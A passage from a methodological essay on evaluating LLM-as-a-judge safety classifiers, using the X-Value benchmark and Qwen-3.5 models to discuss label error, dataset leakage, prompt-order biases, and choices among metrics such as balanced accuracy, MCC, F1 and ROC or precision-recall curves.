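Chen and colleagues discuss cases in which annotators applied requirements that were not in the prompt. Indonesian annotators objected to the claim that Norway had become prosperous without environmental damage, which they considered an overstated comparison. They also expected an answer about indigenous peoples' rights to their forests to refer explicitly to national law. In Japanese, an answer failed if it began by granting some merit to a discriminatory premise, whatever it said afterwards. A judge given the definition-only prompt is unlikely to infer these requirements.

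If a share m of the violations break only rules that the prompt leaves out, even a judge that applies the prompt perfectly will pass them. Its Acc0 will be 100% and its Acc1 will be 100% minus m, a gap of m.

This mismatch probably doesn't account for most of the 2B model's gap, because other models did much better with the same prompt. The ten frontier models that Chen and colleagues tested flagged between 55% and 69% of the violations, compared with 28% for Qwen-3.5-2B. All ten still had gaps of 20 to 42 points. Either a mismatch between the prompt and the labels or a leniency shared by all the models would produce a gap in every model.

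The annotation records the result of every checkpoint, so an evaluator with the full data can tell these explanations apart. The evaluator separates the violations that fail only on checkpoints E or F from the rest and computes the judge's hit rate on each group. Suppose a fifth of the violations fail only on E or F, and the judge flags 3% of these and 34% of the others. Its Acc1 is then 28% overall, but 34% on the violations that the prompt covers at least in part.

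A more direct test is to tell the judge to flag fabricated facts by adding one sentence to the prompt. If the mismatch caused the misses, the hit rate should rise for violations that fail only on E and stay about the same for the others. The rubric prompt also covers every checkpoint, but it changes too much else to isolate this cause.

The checkpoint results are less reliable than the overall labels. For sensitive analogies (checkpoint F), the ten frontier models had F1 scores of only 23% to 32% with the rubric prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the models, but the annotators can also be a source of low agreement. The annotators could use search engines but not language models, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators may have missed some sentence-level failures.

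### Quality controls that work in one direction

Two native speakers annotated the samples in each language, and a third settled their disagreements. Chen and colleagues also ran two quality checks, both of which made the label "inappropriate" more likely.

In the first check, annotators had to mark as inappropriate more than 95% of the answers that three models had unanimously called inappropriate before annotation. Each cell had ten of these answers and ten that all three models had called appropriate. Chen and colleagues set no minimum accuracy for the second group, so an annotator who marked every answer inappropriate would have passed this check.

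For the second check, five models reviewed the answers the annotators had passed. If at least four models failed an answer, the annotators looked at it again. Nobody reviewed the answers the annotators had failed, even though all five models might have passed some of them.

The second check tends to raise Acc0 because it removes from the appropriate class the answers that most strong models would flag. It tends to lower Acc1 because answers that humans judged too strictly stay in the inappropriate class, where a judge that passes them is marked wrong.

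The veto rule makes overly strict verdicts more likely because a single wrongly failed checkpoint is enough to label an acceptable answer "inappropriate". If an annotator wrongly fails an acceptable answer on 2% of checkpoints, and the errors are independent, the annotator will mislabel 13% of acceptable answers over seven checkpoints. At 5%, the figure is 30%. The second annotator and the adjudicator will catch some of these errors.

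To get a balanced set, Chen and colleagues combined 20 answers on which the three models agreed with 30 on which they disagreed in each cell. But about 65% of the samples ended up labelled inappropriate. If the annotators confirmed all the unanimous verdicts, they must have labelled about three quarters of the disputed answers inappropriate. They may have been too strict, or they may have noticed violations the models had missed.

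The selection can create a gap by itself. The three strong models made their initial judgments with almost the same criteria as the definition-only prompt. If their unanimous verdicts held, all three had passed 950 of the 1,674 appropriate answers (57%) but flagged only 950 of the 3,076 violations (31%). The appropriate class therefore contains a larger share of easy samples. A judge that gets every easy sample and 60% of the disputed ones right in both classes would have an Acc0 of 83% and an Acc1 of 72%, a gap of about 10 points, without being lenient.

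### How much label error could explain

Let e be the share of labelled violations that are really acceptable. If the judge treats them like other acceptable answers, the measured Acc1 is a mixture:

$$\text{measured Acc1} = (1 - e)\cdot \text{true Acc1} + e\,(1 - \text{true Acc0})$$

For Qwen-3.5-2B, the measured Acc1 is 28.07%. If its true Acc0 is 97.67%, the formula gives the following.

| Share of violation labels that are wrong | True Acc1 of Qwen-3.5-2B |
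|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 30% | 39% |
| 73% | 98% |

The gap would disappear only if almost three quarters of the violation labels were wrong, which is not plausible. Label errors of 10% or 20% are plausible, but they would lower the measured Acc1 by only a few points. The effect would be even smaller if the mislabelled answers were borderline, since the judge would probably flag those more often than other acceptable answers.

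Label errors in the other direction, where annotators overlook a violation, favour a lenient judge. A judge that passes such a sample is counted as correct, while one that flags it gets a false positive. Qwen-3.5-2B flags only 2.3% of the samples labelled appropriate. If it flags overlooked violations as often as labelled ones, they make up at most about 8% of those samples. The share could be higher if the overlooked violations are subtler, because the model would then flag a smaller proportion of them.

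To estimate the error rates, the evaluator draws a random sample from each class and has new annotators label it without seeing the existing labels or the judge's verdicts. With 200 samples per class, 20 wrong violation labels would put e between about 7% and 15% with 95% confidence. The true Acc1 of the 2B model would be about 30% to 33%.

The sample should include the judge's correct verdicts as well as its mistakes. Rechecking the labels only where the judge was marked wrong can raise its score but never lower it, even if the judge is guessing. Rechecking only the samples labeled as violations has a similar fault, because it leaves labeling errors in the appropriate class uncorrected.

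The evaluator also needs human accuracy for each class. To measure it, the evaluator gives a new group of native speakers the definition-only prompt, without the checkpoints, and scores their verdicts against the existing labels. If they reached 97% on appropriate answers and 70% on violations, a 27-point gap would be normal for people who read the prompt as intended, and the evaluator should compare the model's gap with 27 points rather than with zero. Chen and colleagues report no human accuracy by class, so X-Value has no such baseline.

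### What a rule can score without reading the content

The way a test set was built can let a judge reach high accuracy in both classes without understanding the samples. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, Barrios and Barrios (2026) audited six benchmarks for situational safety, where a model sees an image and a request and has to recognise whether the request is dangerous in that situation. For example, asking for camera settings to photograph trains is harmless from above a rail yard but dangerous on the track.

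Barrios and Barrios tested one of them, the chat part of MSSBench, with a rule based only on image size. The rule labels a case unsafe if the longest side of the image exceeds 640 pixels. It was right on 82.3% of the 1,200 cases, including 93.0% of the safe cases and 71.7% of the unsafe ones. They also queried seven commercial models, four of which appear in the table. The last column gives accuracy on a corrected set of 88 pairs in which image size no longer predicts the label.

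| Judge | Accuracy | Safe cases | Unsafe cases | Gap | Corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 94.3% | 82.5% | 11.8 | 92.0% |
| Image-size rule | 82.3% | 93.0% | 71.7% | 21.3 | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.8% | 96.5% | 61.2% | 35.3 | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 92.5% | 64.2% | 28.3 | 84.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 81.8% | 49.7% | 32.1 | 66.5% |

The rule's accuracy on each class is due entirely to the images' sources. The benchmark's safe images come from a standard photo collection, and its unsafe ones come from the web, where images tend to be larger. Only 7% of the safe images exceed 640 pixels, so the rule is 93% accurate on safe cases. It misses the unsafe images that do not exceed 640 pixels, which are about 28% of them.

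The formulas in the previous section give the size rule a d′ of 2.05 and a criterion of 0.45. An evaluator who saw only these figures would conclude that the rule discriminates well and is somewhat reluctant to flag samples.

Because of the leak, the original score couldn't distinguish a model that used the content of the scene from a rule that used only image size. The leak does not show that the commercial models used image size. Barrios and Barrios found no clear drop in accuracy for any of these models on the 212 cases where the size rule fails. They also found that padding every image to the same size barely affected how well the two best open models ranked the cases.

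File properties revealed little about the labels in the other benchmarks, but some of those benchmarks had different cues. In HoliSafe, a safe and an unsafe case often share an image, so only the wording of the request can distinguish them. Without the image, the best model still reached an area under the ROC curve of 91%, and seven of the fourteen open models did better than with it.

X-Value has no images, but an evaluator can run similar tests on its text. One test would predict the label from answer length, as a counterpart to the size rule. Another would give the judge only the question, to show how well the question alone predicts the label. If either test gives a d′ close to the judge's d′ on full samples, the class accuracies are weak evidence of value judgment.

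To check whether the source of the answers contributes to the gap, the evaluator should compute Acc0 and Acc1 separately for the ordinary answers and for the risky ones that uncensored models wrote. A judge that reacts only to the crude style of some risky answers would pass nearly all the ordinary ones, including polite answers that violate a checkpoint. It would have a high Acc0 and a low Acc1, much like Qwen-3.5-2B, without judging values.

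### Codes, order and the place of the verdict

The definition-only prompt names the appropriate label (coded 0) first. Its output template shows the digits as "0/1" and puts the verdict before the reason. Each of these choices could favour one label.

A model has a label-word bias if it prefers a particular word or digit regardless of the input. It has a position bias if it prefers the option that comes first or last. Some models tend to agree with whatever a question proposes (acquiescence), and others tend to answer "no". Dong and colleagues found a preference for "No" in Qwen3.5 models. This preference could carry over to X-Value's digits, since 0 often stands for "no" or "false".

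Swapping the codes and reversing the order separates these biases from the evidence. Let E be the judge's evidence of a violation in a given answer, b the strength of its preference for the digit 0, and p the strength of its preference for the label that comes first. If the effects add up, the log-odds of the verdict "inappropriate" in each version of the prompt are:

| Version of the prompt | Log-odds of "inappropriate" |
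|---|---|
| Original: 0 = appropriate, appropriate first | E − b − p |
| Codes swapped: 1 = appropriate, appropriate first | E + b − p |
| Order reversed: 0 = appropriate, inappropriate first | E − b + p |
| Both changed: 1 = appropriate, inappropriate first | E + b + p |

Averaging the four versions cancels both preferences and leaves E. Half the difference between the second row and the first is b, and half the difference between the third row and the first is p. The digits in the output template should follow the order of the labels in each version, because otherwise the template adds its own position effect.

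An evaluator who sees only the verdicts can compare the two accuracies before and after swapping the codes. With the equal-width curve from the previous section, Qwen-3.5-2B would give these results after the swap.

| Share of the model's criterion due to a preference for 0 | Acc0 after the swap | Acc1 after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 28% |
| Half | 76% | 76% |
| All | 28% | 98% |

Swapping the codes can also confuse the model, because 1 is an unusual code for the acceptable class, so the evaluator should compute d′ for each version. If d′ falls sharply after the swap, the model is probably mixing up the codes, and neutral labels such as A and B would be a better test.

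Barrios and Barrios tested the version of Qwen3.5-2B that accepts images on MSSBench chat. They replaced the labels SAFE and UNSAFE with YES and NO and, in a separate run, reversed the order of the two examples in the prompt. The area under the ROC curve was 85.9% originally, 85.4% with the new labels and 81.3% with the reversed examples. The new labels hardly changed the ranking, but reversing the examples made it worse, so example order can affect discriminability as well as the threshold.

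The order of the verdict and the reason matters because a language model writes its answer from left to right. When the verdict comes first, the model can only justify a verdict it has already given. When the reason comes first, the model has to describe the answer before it chooses a digit, and it may detect a violation that it would otherwise have passed. The test is to swap the two fields in the template and compare Acc0 and Acc1 between the two orders. The order should matter less for models that reason at length before they write the record.

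Removing the fixed labels can change the result even more. Barrios and Barrios showed Qwen3.5-2B 150 pairs of scenes with the user's request and no safety instruction, and three other models judged whether each reply warned of a risk. The replies contained a warning for 55% of the unsafe scenes and 45% of the safe ones. If a warning counts as a verdict of "unsafe", the model is right on about 55% of each class, so there is no gap between the two accuracies but also almost no discrimination. On the same pairs, the model's label scores ranked the unsafe scene higher 92% of the time. The prompts also differed, so the answer format alone may not explain the contrast.

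Another check is to give the judge an input with no content, such as "N/A" in place of the question and the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed this in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) as the first step of contextual calibration, which uses the model's probabilities on such inputs to correct its verdicts on real ones. Barrios and Barrios use a grey image for the same purpose.

An empty input is not quite neutral for value judgments, because an empty answer violates no values and "appropriate" is a reasonable label for it. The evaluator should therefore submit the empty input twice, once with the original codes and once with the codes swapped. If the judge outputs 0 both times, it is biased toward that digit. If it outputs 0 and then 1, it has labeled the empty answer appropriate both times, which may be a sensible interpretation of the task.

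Chen and colleagues report none of these checks, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the 2B model's criterion of 1.29 comes from a bias towards 0 or towards the first label. The direction of such a bias is also hard to predict. In Yue's study of toxicity labelling, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57% of all comments, so models from this family are not always biased towards the harmless label.

### Rewording the prompt

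A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two sets of questions about values. PVQ40 has 40 short portraits of people, and the model rates on a six-point scale how much it resembles each one. INVP has 1,613 scenarios, and in each the model picks one of two values and one of two actions.

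For each question, Du and colleagues generated five paraphrases, four versions with spelling errors, and three versions that swapped the contents of the answer options, changed their order, or replaced numbers with letters. Each model answered every version ten times. The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once in the ten runs. The table gives the rates for the choice of action in INVP.

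| Model | Original wording | Paraphrases | Option order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.3% | 31.1% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27% | 25.4% | 42.7% |

A flip rate near 30% can come from a small amount of random variation. If a model gave its less common answer 3.4% of the time on each question, about 29% of the questions would show at least one change in ten runs. Variation this small would have little effect on Acc0 or Acc1.

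The flip rate also measures consistency only within one wording, so it can miss answers that change between wordings. On PVQ40, Mistral-7B gave the same answer in all ten runs of every version, but after small changes to the prompt only 20.5% of its answers matched the original ones. This figure is low partly because PVQ40 uses a six-point scale and a one-point move counts as a change. Agreement was generally higher on the two-option scenarios.

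Llama-3-8B had a clear position bias towards the second option. When Du and colleagues swapped the contents of the two options, only 36% of its choices of action matched the originals. Random choices would match about half the time, so position often outweighed content. When only the labels changed between numbers and letters, about 87% of its choices stayed the same, which suggests that the labels mattered little. If the position bias carried over to X-Value's prompt, where "inappropriate" comes second, it would lower Acc0 and raise Acc1.

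The answer format mattered too. Du and colleagues asked the models to give their views in about five sentences of free text, and another model classified the stance of each reply. The most common stance agreed with the tested model's multiple-choice answer on 57% to 69% of the INVP scenarios but only 10% to 30% of the PVQ40 items. Some of the disagreement arose because a free-text reply can be neutral or take no position, which the two-option format does not allow.

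Asking a judge to reconsider its verdict is not a reliable check. In another test, a second copy of the same model argued against the first copy's choice. Llama-3-8B changed its choice after a single round in 91.9% of the scenarios, and the test did not depend on whether the first choice was reasonable. The models' stated confidence also correlated only weakly with their consistency (between −0.36 and 0.30). Before using a small model's confidence ratings as evidence scores, an evaluator should check that they rank violations above appropriate answers.

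These questions are about a model's own priorities and have no correct answers, so the study measures stability rather than accuracy. Barrios and Barrios provide more direct evidence about the gap. They calculated how much more accurate Qwen3.5-2B's verdicts on MSSBench chat would be with the best single threshold. The gain ranged from 1.5 to 10.3 points depending on the prompt's wording. With the same model and images, the model's threshold was close to the best one under one wording and far from it under another.

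An evaluator should therefore run the judge with about five wordings of the prompt and compute Acc0, Acc1, d′ and c for each. People should first check that the wordings mean the same thing. In the study by Du and colleagues, three students answered the original and paraphrased questions and made the same choice in 95% of cases on PVQ40 and 91% on a sample of INVP, so some of the changes in the models' answers may reflect real differences in meaning.

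A random sample of 200 answers per class is enough to detect large effects, because each version of the prompt judges the same answers. Let n be the number of answers in a class, u the number that change from wrong to right under the new version, and v the number that change from right to wrong. The accuracy changes by (u − v)/n, with a standard error of

$$\frac{\sqrt{u + v - (u - v)^2/n}}{n}$$

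If a new prompt wording corrects 30 of 200 verdicts on violations and turns 10 correct ones wrong, Acc1 rises by 10 points, give or take 6. The margin would be up to 10 points if each wording were tested on a separate sample of 200. The report should give the range of Acc0 and Acc1 over all the wordings, since the 95% interval for Qwen-3.5-2B's Acc1 accounts for the choice of samples but not the choice of prompt.

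## Choosing a summary metric when the classes are unequal

An evaluator who trusts the labels and the prompt still has two accuracies for each judge, and will want a single number to compare several judges. Which judge ranks first can depend on the metric. Chen and colleagues tested ten frontier models with the rubric prompt, and four of them each rank first on a different measure. The balanced accuracies and F1 scores below are calculated from the published class accuracies.

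| Model | Overall accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 (violations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.6% | 81.5% | 86.3% | −7.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus | 81.5% | 82.9% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.7% | 76.3% | 87.0% | −36.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.4% | 80.5% | 85.3% | −5.7 |

Sampling error could explain some of this, since Opus 4.5 and Qwen-3.5-Plus differ by little more than a point on both kinds of accuracy. But it cannot explain why Opus 4.6 has the best F1 of the ten models even though it flags 42% of the appropriate answers.

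The gap is the worst of the four numbers to choose by, since a coin-flipping judge would win with a gap of zero.

### What each metric measures

The next table gives the usual summary metrics for Qwen-3.5-2B and for two judges that never read the answers. It uses the reconstructed counts: 863 violations flagged (TP), 2,212 violations passed (FN), 39 appropriate answers flagged (FP) and 1,635 appropriate answers passed (TN). Violations are the positive class unless a row is marked otherwise.

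| Metric | Formula | Qwen-3.5-2B | Always "inappropriate" | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | (Acc0 + Acc1) / 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Youden's J | Acc0 + Acc1 − 1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.28 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1, violations positive | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
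| F1, appropriate positive | 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) | 0.59 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation | see below | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohen's κ | (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | needs graded scores | 0.63 to 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | needs graded scores | unknown | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Unlike overall accuracy, balanced accuracy gives both classes the same weight. Youden's J is the same measure on a scale where guessing scores 0. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021) illustrates J with students who copy some of the answers to a yes-or-no exam and guess the rest. J equals the fraction they copied, however often they guess "yes". By this measure, Qwen-3.5-2B performs like a judge that copies 26% of the annotators' labels and passes 97% of the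 other samples without reading them. Balanced accuracy does not indicate whether a model errs more by passing inappropriate samples or by rejecting appropriate ones, as the comparison of Gemma and Phi showed.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is another name for Acc1. F1 is their harmonic mean, so it is low when either is low. The formula leaves out the appropriate answers that the judge passed, so adding more of them would not change F1.

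F1 also depends on which class the evaluator calls positive. Qwen-3.5-2B scores 0.43 when violations are the positive class, which is worse than a coin flip. The same verdicts score 0.59, better than a coin flip, when appropriate answers are the positive class. Macro-F1, the mean of the two scores, is 0.51 whichever class is called positive, but Collot and colleagues point out that both scores still vary with the proportion of each class.

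Chen and colleagues treat violations as positive and report overall F1 scores of 81% to 87% for the frontier models with the rubric prompt. Those scores are only 2 to 8 points above the 79% that a program gets by flagging everything. GPT-5.2 scores about 83% even though it flags 63% of the appropriate answers.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts when both take the values 0 and 1:

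$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The formula for the Matthews correlation coefficient gives 0/0 when a model assigns every sample the same label. Chicco and Jurman (2020) use a limit argument to set the value to zero in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*.

Cohen's κ compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree if each labelled at random but kept their own rate of flagging. Qwen-3.5-2B agrees with the annotators on 52.6% of samples, and 40.9% would be expected by chance. Collot and colleagues object that κ measures consistency between raters, whereas an evaluator with trusted labels wants to measure accuracy. They add that κ can fall towards zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well.

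### Balanced accuracy or Matthews correlation

Chicco and colleagues credit Brodersen and colleagues (2010) with making the case for balanced accuracy over overall accuracy. The case for MCC is that it is high only when a classifier is accurate on both classes and both kinds of verdict are usually right. In one of Chicco and Jurman's examples, a classifier labels 90 of 91 sick patients and all 9 healthy patients as sick. Its accuracy is 90% and its F1 is 95%, but its MCC is −0.03. Its balanced accuracy is 49%, which also reveals the failure.

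Balanced accuracy and the MCC diverge when one class is very rare. Chicco and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises 90,000 of 100,000 positives and 9 of 10 negatives. Its balanced accuracy is 90%, but its MCC is 0.03. It labels 10,000 positives as negative, so a negative verdict is almost always wrong. They call balanced accuracy misleading here. I would make the narrower claim that the classifier does tell the classes apart, but its individual negative verdicts are unreliable.

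The same paper concedes that MCC depends on the test set's mix of classes, which is often arbitrary. Let w₀ and w₁ be the shares of appropriate answers and violations, and f the share of samples that the judge flags. Then

$$\text{MCC} = J \cdot \sqrt{\frac{w_0\, w_1}{f(1-f)}}$$

In another of the paper's examples, a classifier with 70% accuracy on both classes has an MCC of 0.4 on a balanced set, while a better one, with 80% on both, has an MCC of 0.3 on a set with 5% positives. Chicco and colleagues therefore recommend J for comparing classifiers tested on different data. Sampling quotas set X-Value's class mix, so the 2B model's MCC of 0.31 depends partly on those quotas. If 1% of the samples were violations, the same two accuracies would give an MCC of 0.16.

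Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy for a different reason. They use judges to measure how often various models break a rule, and the measured difference between two models' violation rates is the true difference multiplied by J. If the true difference is 10 points, Qwen-3.5-2B as the judge would show a difference of about 2.6 points. Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B, the largest model in the family, has an Acc0 of 96.89% and an Acc1 of 55.59%, and would show 5.2 points.

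This argument leaves out sampling noise, which also depends on the judge. The variance of a measured rate is f(1 − f) divided by the number of answers, so the number of answers needed to detect a small difference is proportional to f(1 − f)/J². By the formula above, an imperfect judge needs 1/MCC² times as many answers as a perfect one.

This calculation favours a different judge in one of Collot and colleagues' own examples. On a set with 20% violations, judge A catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while judge B catches 20% and has no false positives. Balanced accuracy is 61% for A and 60% for B, and Collot and colleagues call A the correct choice. But A's MCC is 0.35 and B's is 0.41, so detecting the same small difference between models would take about a third more answers with A than with B.

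Balanced accuracy is the better metric when samples are very large. Sampling noise is then negligible, and most of the remaining error comes from the judge scoring some models' answers more strictly than others'. A higher J makes that error smaller relative to the true difference between models.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that best ranked five models in 75% of cases, compared with 71% for macro-F1, 68% for overall accuracy and 62% for F1. The simulation did not include MCC. It drew each judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate independently between 0 and 1, so about half the judges were worse than random, which makes the result less informative about choosing between two decent judges.

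J, MCC and κ are equal when the judge flags the same share of samples as the annotators, so the choice between them doesn't matter. Otherwise the choice depends on the use, and *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess clinical AI models, finds that there is still no universally agreed standard.

### ROC or precision-recall curves

For judges that give graded scores, there is a similar dispute about which curve to report. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that readers misjudge ROC plots when positives are rare. A false-alarm rate of 2% looks negligible on the plot, but 2% of a large negative class can outnumber all the true positives. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, so those false positives show up as lower precision.

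If violations made up 1% of the samples instead of 65%, Qwen-3.5-2B's precision would drop from 96% to 11%, while its point on the ROC plot would not move.

The baseline also changes with the dataset, because a random judge's area under the precision-recall curve equals the share of positives. An area of 0.65 is no better than chance on X-Value but would be excellent on data with 1% violations. Collot and colleagues reject the precision-recall area for this reason and accept the ROC area. On their datasets, the ROC area had a correlation of 0.88 with J, compared with 0.56 for F1.

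Chicco and Jurman disagreed in 2020, advising researchers without a fixed threshold to look at the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves but to focus on precision-recall. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they went further and proposed MCC as the standard metric.

Saito and Rehmsmeier acknowledge that each point on a ROC curve corresponds to a point on the precision-recall curve once the class share is known. They also say that the final test data should ideally have the same class mix as the population. X-Value has a far higher share of violations than most real traffic is likely to have, so a precision-recall curve drawn directly from it would overstate every judge's precision on that traffic. An evaluator should recompute precision at the expected class share before drawing the curve.

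### Reweighting to real use

If Acc0 and Acc1 stay the same, an evaluator can calculate overall accuracy and precision for any mix of answers. Overall accuracy is the weighted average from the first part of the worked example, with the new shares as weights. Precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{w_1 \cdot \text{Acc1}}{w_1 \cdot \text{Acc1} + w_0\,(1 - \text{Acc0})}$$

The table applies both formulas to the smallest and largest Qwen-3.5 models. The first row is X-Value's own mix, and the others are assumptions.

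| Share of violations | Accuracy, 2B | Accuracy, 397B | Better constant labeller | Precision, 2B | Precision, 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 52.6% | 70.2% | 65% | 96% | 97% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 92.8% | 90% | 57% | 67% |
| 5% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 95% | 39% | 48% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 96.5% | 99% | 11% | 15% |

When 1% of samples are violations, the small model scores higher than the large one, although it catches half as many violations. Its lead comes entirely from its Acc0, which is 0.78 points higher. That difference is 13 answers out of 1,674, well within sampling error. The small model leads whenever violations make up less than 2.8% of samples, because the 0.78 points then outweigh the large model's 27.5-point advantage on violations.

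Both models have lower overall accuracy than a program that passes every sample. A judge beats that program only if more than half of its flags are correct, because each correct flag adds one right verdict and each false positive removes one. For that to happen, violations must make up at least 7.7% of the samples for the 2B model and 5.3% for the 397B model.

The precision figures are uncertain because they depend on small false-alarm rates. When 1% of samples are violations, the 95% intervals for Acc0 alone give a precision of 8% to 14% for the 2B model and 12% to 19% for the 397B model.

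### When the class accuracies do not carry over

Reweighting assumes that only the proportions change, so that violations and appropriate answers are each about as easy to recognise in real use as they are in X-Value. There are good reasons to doubt this for both kinds of answer. Strong models disagreed about most of X-Value's answers, and all of its questions concern public issues. Most answers from a general-purpose assistant are about things like recipes or spreadsheets, which a judge should rarely flag.

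When 1% of answers are violations, the 2B model's precision would rise from 11% to 36% if it wrongly flagged 0.5% of real appropriate answers instead of 2.3%. If real violations were subtler and it caught only 10% of them, its precision would fall to 4% at the original false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) deals with the share of views, rather than items, that go to content breaking a platform's rules. If widely viewed items are harder to judge, the error rates for this measure need to be weighted by views, and an ordinary validation set will give the wrong ones. Judges may also be more lenient towards answers from models related to them, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation of their method.

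The safest check is to label answers from the intended use. To estimate precision, the evaluator only needs to label a random sample of flagged answers. If 22 of 200 flags are correct, precision is 11%, with a 95% interval from 7% to 16%. Recall is harder to estimate because the missed violations are scattered among the passes. If 1% of answers are violations, people would have to label 1,000 of the 2B model's passes to find about seven missed violations.

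### What the errors cost

None of these metrics asks how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag an acceptable answer. Expected cost does. If a false positive costs 1 and a miss costs k, the expected cost per answer is

$$w_1\,(1 - \text{Acc1})\,k + w_0\,(1 - \text{Acc0})$$

For 10,000 answers with 1% violations, the two models and the two constant labellers would make these errors:

| Judge | Missed violations | False positives |
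|---|---|---|
| Always "appropriate" | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 72 | 231 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B-A17B | 44 | 308 |
| Always "inappropriate" | 0 | 9,900 |

If a miss counts as less than about 5.5 false positives, passing everything gives the lowest weighted error. Between 5.5 and 216, the 397B model gives the lowest, and above 216, flagging everything does. The 2B model never gives the lowest weighted error, even though its overall accuracy is higher than the 397B model's at this class share.

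The same is true whatever the share of violations. If an evaluator sent a random 75% of the answers to the 397B model and passed the rest unread, the false-alarm rate would match the 2B model's 2.3%, but the evaluator would catch 42% of the violations instead of 28%. This comparison ignores the price of running the models, which could still favour the small one.

The other metrics imply a value of k, the weight of a miss relative to a false positive. Overall accuracy weights the two errors equally. Ranking judges by balanced accuracy is equivalent to setting k to w₀/w₁, which is 0.54 on X-Value and 99 when 1% of answers are violations. An evaluator who would not defend those values should choose k directly. If people disagree about k, they can use a cost curve, which shows the expected cost over a range of class shares and error costs. Saito and Rehmsmeier review cost curves among other alternatives.

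A single k is still a simplification, because missing an incitement to violence is worse than missing a one-sided account of a tax reform. If the labels distinguish kinds of violation, the evaluator can give each kind its own weight.

### Correcting a reported violation rate

Counting a judge's verdicts misstates how many answers are violations, as it did on X-Value. The count is too high when violations are rare and too low when they are common. Qwen-3.5-2B would flag 2.6% of answers if 1% were violations and 4.9% if 10% were. Its flag rate would be correct only if 3.1% of answers were violations, because its false positives and misses would then cancel.

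*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It solves the formula for the flagged share to get the true share:

$$\text{estimated share of violations} = \frac{f - (1 - \text{Acc0})}{\text{Acc0} + \text{Acc1} - 1}$$

The correction divides by J, so it is impossible for a judge that cannot tell the classes apart, because J is then zero. For a weak judge, J is small and dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator. For Qwen-3.5-2B, errors grow by a factor of 3.9. If the model flagged 3% of a large set of answers, the estimated violation rate would be 2.6%, but the uncertainty in Acc0 alone would give a range from zero to 4.9%. The correction also assumes that the class accuracies carry over.

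*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stay within the boundaries set for a task. Its judge flags violations too often, so correcting for the judge's errors lowers the estimated violation rate. The paper's main results are the violations that a program could verify and an uncorrected estimate that adds the judge's flags. It reports the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis because the error rates used in the correction come from a pilot audit.

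### The minimum report

A report on a judge should give its accuracy on each class with confidence intervals, the class share of the test set, and the scores of the two constant labellers. It should also include one summary metric and the reason that metric suits the intended use. Balanced accuracy suits comparisons between judges tested on different datasets. MCC at the expected class share suits a judge used to compare violation rates across models, and expected cost suits one used to screen answers. The report should also give precision at the class share expected in use.

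The example below uses Qwen-3.5-2B as a screening tool. It assumes that 1% of answers are violations and that a miss is as bad as 20 false positives.

| Item | Qwen-3.5-2B, definition-only prompt |
|---|---|
| Acc0 | 97.7% (96.8 to 98.3%), 1,635 of 1,674 |
| Acc1 | 28.1% (26.5 to 29.7%), 863 of 3,075 |
| Class share in the test set | 35% appropriate, 65% inappropriate |
| Overall accuracy | 52.6%; always "appropriate" 35%, always "inappropriate" 65% |
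| Expected cost per 10,000 answers | 1,669; always "appropriate" 2,000, always "inappropriate" 9,900 |
| Precision at 1% violations | 11% (8 to 14%, from the uncertainty in Acc0) |

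## Comparing models of different sizes

Chen and colleagues ran seven models from one family on X-Value with the definition-only prompt. The smallest is Qwen-3.5-2B. The table gives each model's overall accuracy, class accuracies and gap. Balanced accuracy, d′ and c are calculated from these figures. In a name such as 35B-A3B, the first number is the model's total parameters in billions, and the second is how many billions it uses at each step.

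| Model | Overall accuracy | Acc0 | Acc1 | Gap | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
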